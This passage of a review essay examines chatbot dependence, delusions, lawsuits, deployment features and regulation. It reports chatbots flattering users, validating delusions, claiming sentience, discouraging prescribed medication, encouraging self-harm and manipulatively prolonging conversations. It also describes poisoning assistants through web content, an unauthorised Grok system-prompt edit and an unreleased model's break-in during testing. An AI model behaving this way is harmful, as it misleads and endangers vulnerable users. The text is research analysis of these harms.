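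Twelve histories (10.5%) also contained visible harm, such as distress or dependency that the researchers could connect to the chatbot. In these histories, users often moved from describing a problem to letting the chatbot judge it. One man repeatedly asked a chatbot called Psychologist to interpret the behaviour of a woman he liked, and then asked it whether he should keep seeing her. A woman who had asked for advice about her boyfriend told the chatbot that she would hold it responsible if they broke up.

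Another user felt guilty about not spending enough time with her companion, but also credited it with helping to keep her alive. A third thanked her chatbot for getting her through some of the hardest times in her life. It had encouraged her to seek human support, but she couldn't afford a therapist. It is hard to tell from such a record whether she would have been better off without the chatbot.

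The histories are also a poor guide to how reliance develops over months. Among the 63 people whose records had usable dates, half of the histories covered less than a day.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

A company can cause distress by changing a chatbot that people are attached to. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) recounts that many users were distraught when Replika scaled back its romantic features. Users reacted the same way in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash led the company to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users, but in early 2026 it announced that it would withdraw the model in February.

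*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English after the August change. One Japanese user had cried all morning over losing what felt like a close friend. Others complained of more practical problems, such as the new model reasoning badly or contradicting itself.

Users campaigned for GPT-4o under the hashtag #keep4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 of their posts by theme. About 30% were about people's experiences with the model, including companionship and creative work, or their trust in OpenAI. Another 10% were about users' rights and how companies should govern AI. The posts can't show what share of ChatGPT's users grieved, because campaigners are unusually committed and one person can post many times.

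They do show that people can become strongly attached to a general assistant that was not marketed as a companion. These users cared more about how a chatbot talked than about its general ability. They wanted the old model back, often because they found its successors cold, even though GPT-5 was newer and generally more capable.

### Delusions

A delusion is a fixed belief that someone keeps despite strong evidence against it. A well-documented case can establish that a chatbot reinforced a delusion and show how the conversation unfolded. It can't show how often this happens, and it can rarely show that the chatbot caused the illness, because nobody knows whether the person would have become ill without the chatbot.

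*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on a transcript of the patient's conversation with GPT-4o. The patient, a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history, came to hospital after a week of severe insomnia and grandiose beliefs. GPT-4o had told him he might be at the frontier of human consciousness. It gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but it also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug at first, citing the chatbot's advice.

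The episode had begun after he took psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine, and Shah and Morrin think drugs were the more likely cause. He later called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". The case is better evidence that a chatbot influenced a medical decision than that it made him ill.

In other cases, illness came before heavy use or had another possible cause. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and confusion, so doctors investigated physical causes.

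*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm that users, relatives and friends had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. Clinicians found delusions in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Validation may have been more common than this, since the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about it. Common consequences included isolation, broken relationships and lost jobs, and four accounts described a death by suicide. About a third of the people had a previous psychiatric diagnosis.

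Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its sycophantic update and extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations, which may have contributed. But more people were also using chatbots by then, and the support group began collecting accounts that August, when recent cases would have been easiest to remember.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the full logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, a total of 391,562 messages. In a typical pattern, the user suggested an idea and the chatbot rephrased it, praised it and extended it into something grander. Chatbots attributed great significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Conversations continued more than twice as long after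 a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. People may become more affectionate when they are already deeply involved, so this doesn't show that romance prolonged the conversations.

The chatbots responded inconsistently when users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which happened in 69 messages. They discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The researchers had no logs from ordinary users for comparison, so they can't tell whether any of this behaviour was more common in these conversations than in others.

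Most of the chats that named a model were with GPT-4o. But *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on conversations from 18 people who had reported such spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways characteristic of the spirals.

Making chatbots more accurate might not be enough to prevent false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who weighs evidence perfectly rationally while talking to a chatbot that favours whatever the user already thinks. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made the modelled user less likely to become convinced of something false, but didn't prevent it, because the chatbot could still select facts that supported one side.

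The main figure for frequency is OpenAI's estimate, cited by Shah and Morrin, that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The estimate comes from automated analysis of conversations and includes people whatever the cause of their illness, many of whom would surely have been ill without ChatGPT.

### Lawsuits

Families and governments have gone to court over such harms. Nguyen and colleagues describe *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which the mother of Sewell Setzer III filed in 2024 after he died by suicide at 14. She alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, treated it as a romantic partner and withdrew from life offline. According to Moore and colleagues, two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, whose allegations included dependency, delusions and suicide.

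On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and has encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

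The companies have made changes in response to such concerns. Moore and colleagues report that Character.AI said it would end open-ended role play for under-18s, and that OpenAI announced in August 2025 that ChatGPT would direct people in crisis to sources of help. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that its protections for different age groups lead the industry, that no system can be perfect, and that it would work with states on rules for all AI companies.

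Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the states' suits may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the teen version is any safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of the protections in it don't work as intended.

The states still have to prove their claims. They sued under consumer protection laws, which concern whether OpenAI misled the public about safety, so a court could rule against the company without deciding whether ChatGPT caused any particular death.

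## Company, campaign and legal documents: how deployment is changing

The lawsuits challenge product decisions by OpenAI and Character.AI, and companies keep making new ones. They can give a chatbot a memory, a voice or a personality, let it message users first, or sell advertising beside its answers.

### New features for existing models

The table gives a prominent example of each feature and the evidence from the experiments in earlier sections.

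| Feature | Example | Company's stated purpose | Evidence that it makes a chatbot more compelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | ChatGPT, tested from February 2024 and extended to all past conversations in April 2025 | More relevant answers, with less repetition | Weak: no clear gain in closeness or liking |
| Voice | ChatGPT, September 2023 | A more intuitive way to use it | Weak: no significant effect on dependence |
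| Messages the chatbot sends first | Meta's AI characters, in tests by July 2025 | Bringing users back | Untested |
| Companion characters | Meta's AI Studio, July 2024 | Entertainment and self-expression | Good for a warm style and tuned replies, untested for the character itself |
| Advertising | ChatGPT, announced in January 2026 and tested from February | Paying for free and cheap access | Untested in this form |

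Memory and voice are now ordinary features of the big assistants, and ChatGPT's users can turn memory off. Memory may matter more for giving chatbots a reason to message users first than for how it feels in conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI gave its highest-paying subscribers a preview of Pulse, which uses their past chats to research topics overnight and presents the results in the morning.

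Meta's follow-up messages were more openly aimed at keeping users. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training its chatbot characters to follow up with people who had recently sent them at least five messages, and to stop if they got no answer. Meta could easily measure how much these follow-ups increase use by withholding them from a random group of users.

Companies that started with general assistants have added companion characters. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added Ani, a flirtatious animated character, to its chatbot Grok. Companies have since restricted characters for minors. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its characters while it built a new version.

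OpenAI promised to label adverts, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and never let them influence those answers. It also said it would not show them to minors or next to conversations about health or politics. The persuasion experiments have little bearing on an advert under an answer, which is much like one beside a search result. They are more relevant to a chatbot that recommends a sponsor's product in its own words, which OpenAI has ruled out.

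Advertising could still change how companies tune their chatbots, because longer conversations leave room for more adverts. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep Claude free of adverts, citing the incentive to prolong conversations as a reason.

Companies can also use post-training to make a chatbot less likely to encourage dependence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, for which the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI says the update cut responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The company also began publishing test results for emotional reliance. OpenAI set the standards itself, and the figures describe the chatbot's replies rather than how users fared. Post-training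 could presumably increase such behaviour just as quickly.

### Grok's changed instructions

One change to a chatbot's instructions can quickly reach a large audience, as happened with Grok in May 2025. According to xAI, someone bypassed its review process early on 14 May and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of the Grok account on the social network X. The change required Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and it began raising "white genocide" in South Africa with people who had asked about something else. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

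The edit applied to everyone who used the account. But nobody measured whether it changed anyone's views, and it was so clumsy that users noticed it within hours. The hidden instruction Velez and colleagues tested was much subtler, and it barely changed opinions over eight weeks. Users are likely to notice a message blunt enough to persuade many of them.

Publishing the prompts did not prevent a second failure. In July 2025, after another change to its instructions, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI had to withdraw the change. Outsiders can read a published prompt, but they still have to trust that it is the one in use. The prompt also doesn't reveal what the company rewarded in post-training.

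### Campaigns that text with AI

Political campaigns used chatbots in the 2026 midterm elections by texting voters and letting AI handle the replies, so they did not need a popular assistant of their own. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns doing this. The campaigns gave a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage voters, and the chatbot could then hold thousands of conversations a day. It recorded what voters cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds.

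One of these campaigns belonged to Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to restrict new data centres. He told CBS News that the decision to use chatbots was probably the most complicated of his campaign, but that they were another way to make voters feel heard.

NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) gives figures from companies that sell chatbots to campaigns. One of them, Convos, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and had signed up roughly half of the 100 it wanted for 2026. Its chatbot replies within 30 seconds in any language. A human nearly always writes the first text, and the chatbot takes over if the voter answers.

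Another company, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts by July and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Its partner Marty Santalucia said that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, so 0.5% to 2% of the people contacted would do so. That is close to the response rate Chen and colleagues got from their adverts on Meta's platforms.

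Suppose 5% of the people in 30,000 conversations changed their minds for at least five weeks, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment on college fees. That would be 1,500 people, spread across all the company's clients. A change of that size could decide a very close local race but would hardly matter in most others. The true number may well be lower, because people who chat with a campaign often support it already.

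A chatbot that reaches supporters could still help a campaign if it gets them to vote or donate, much as chatbots got sympathisers to sign petitions. Campaigns also use the conversations to learn what each voter wants and to shape later messages. The companies report numbers of texts and replies, which don't show whether any of this won votes.

It is unclear how common the practice was. NPR found that many clients did not want publicity, partly because they were unsure how the public would react. Experts told NPR that Republicans had adopted AI faster than Democrats.

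Some people in the texting business object to using AI this way. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, doesn't think it is ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters, though he says a disclaimer would make it a lot better. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive campaigns, worries that a chatbot could give false information or be tricked into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. A Cleveland voter who had received up to five political texts a day found them annoying.

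California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule in July. Such rules may not reduce persuasion much, since labelling political messages as AI-generated made little difference in experiments. Warnings about a chatbot's agenda reduced persuasion more, but they may add little to a candidate's texts, because people already know that the candidate wants their vote. Disclosure could have a larger effect on replies and donations, if people are less willing to spend time talking to a machine.

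Model providers can also restrict how campaigns use their models. OpenAI limits the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. But a campaign can use another provider or run an open model itself. Akillion, one of the firms in NPR's report, sells a platform for clients to run their own chatbots.

### Shaping what other chatbots say

Campaigns and governments can also try to influence the assistants that voters already use. Many assistants search the web before answering, so someone who publishes enough material may get it into their answers. The best-known attempt is by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time.

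A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found repetition in far fewer answers, about 5%. According to the study, chatbots mostly cited the network when more reliable sites had published little on the subject. The two studies' questions differed, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

If gaps in coverage are the main weakness, small races are the most exposed. A candidate for county judge may have written most of what is online about the race, and could shape a chatbot's answer without a secret network. Anthropic found that people were most likely to ask Claude for help deciding in less prominent races. Neither study measured whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

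### Safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions each would require. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each treat persuasion differently in theirs.

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI graded four tracked risks from low to critical: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) removed persuasion from the list. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political use and its investigations of misuse, such as covert influence campaigns.

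To stay in the framework, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems it poses needed solutions across society. Evidence that opinions drift back within weeks partly supports this argument. But an election held before the effect fades can't be rerun, and an operator in daily contact with users could keep renewing the effect.

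Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI no longer seemed to treat persuasion as a core risk and might now see it as a matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI is rewriting the framework again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes this to the hacking ability of the company's Astra model and to a break-in by another unreleased model during testing. Neither reason involves persuasion. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI still assessed Astra under the existing framework.

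Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. The company calls this threshold exploratory. It recommends moderate security for models that reach the threshold, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

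According to Google DeepMind (2026), its manipulation studies measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it influences people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues used this approach with Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026), which covers a newer model, has a chapter on harmful manipulation that includes testing by outsiders.

However, the changes that matter most here might not trigger a repeat of these tests. Google DeepMind assesses a new model before its first release. It fully reassesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, which the company judges partly by the model's size and its scores on general tests. Meta's characters became much more engaging while their scores on such tests barely moved or fell. Google DeepMind may also run a lighter version of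 its manipulation tests after post-training, which could catch a similar change. But a new system prompt, or a product that sends the first message, doesn't create a new version of the model.

The threshold would also miss small effects on huge audiences. A chatbot that moved 100 million people by a tenth of a point wouldn't substantially change any one person's beliefs. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk adds the more general criticism that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

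Anthropic has not set a threshold for persuasion. A footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but called the ability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in the policy. The thresholds in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them. To address sabotage, the policy suggests that developers gather evidence that their models aren't inclined to manipulate users. Anthropic leaves less catastrophic harms to its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society.

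### Laws on companions and manipulation

Safety frameworks are mostly voluntary, but several governments have passed binding rules. These four were all in force by December 2026.

| Law | In force since | Main limits on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that are likely to cause significant harm |
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Requires reminders that the companion isn't human, and a plan for users at risk of suicide |
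| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Requires similar safeguards, with extra protection for minors |
| China's interim measures on human-like AI | 15 July 2026 | Sets design rules for emotional services and limits content for minors |

The EU ban is the broadest, because it applies to any AI system and covers both persuasion and companionship. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if these techniques also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause prohibits exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

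The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban considerably. A companion chatbot that hints at a secret to delay a goodbye uses a manipulative technique, but 82 extra seconds of conversation is hardly a significant harm. A hidden political instruction would be deceptive, but regulators might struggle to prove harm if it influenced each person as little as the one in the field experiment did. The ban would apply most clearly to, for example, a chatbot that pressured a vulnerable user into handing over their savings.

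New York's law covers systems that simulate a continuing human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The operator must tell users at the start that they aren't talking to a human, and again at least every three hours in a long conversation. It must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

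The law appears to apply only to systems with all three features, so an operator might avoid it by dropping the unprompted questions. Its test includes memory but not a warm conversational style, although warmth increased attachment more than memory did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not those used only for tasks such as customer service. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

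An earlier draft would also have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging heavier use, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Operators therefore remain free under the law to train a companion to prolong conversations, let it send the first message or have it complain when a user leaves.

The reminders both states require probably won't do much to limit attachment, because ever since ELIZA people have confided in programs they knew were machines. A reminder may help someone who is confused about what they are talking to, but it is less likely to help someone who loves a chatbot they already know is a machine.

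China's rules deal more directly with emotional dependence, which Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) describes as a growing risk. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* reports that five government agencies published the rules on 10 April 2026. Under the December 2025 draft, providers were not to make dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal, and were to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Article 10 of the final rules sets design requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*.

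Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that human-like AI services in China may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits. Providers are liable if they don't comply, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. These rules could restrict an AI companion that threatens suicide when a teenager tries to leave, a behaviour that neither American law specifically addresses.

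The final rules cover fewer products than the draft did. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*, they apply only to services that offer sustained emotional interaction, and exclude customer-service bots and productivity tools. The rules could therefore leave out a general assistant sold for work, even if some users talk to it every night for company. The people who mourned GPT-4o had become attached to a general assistant of this kind.
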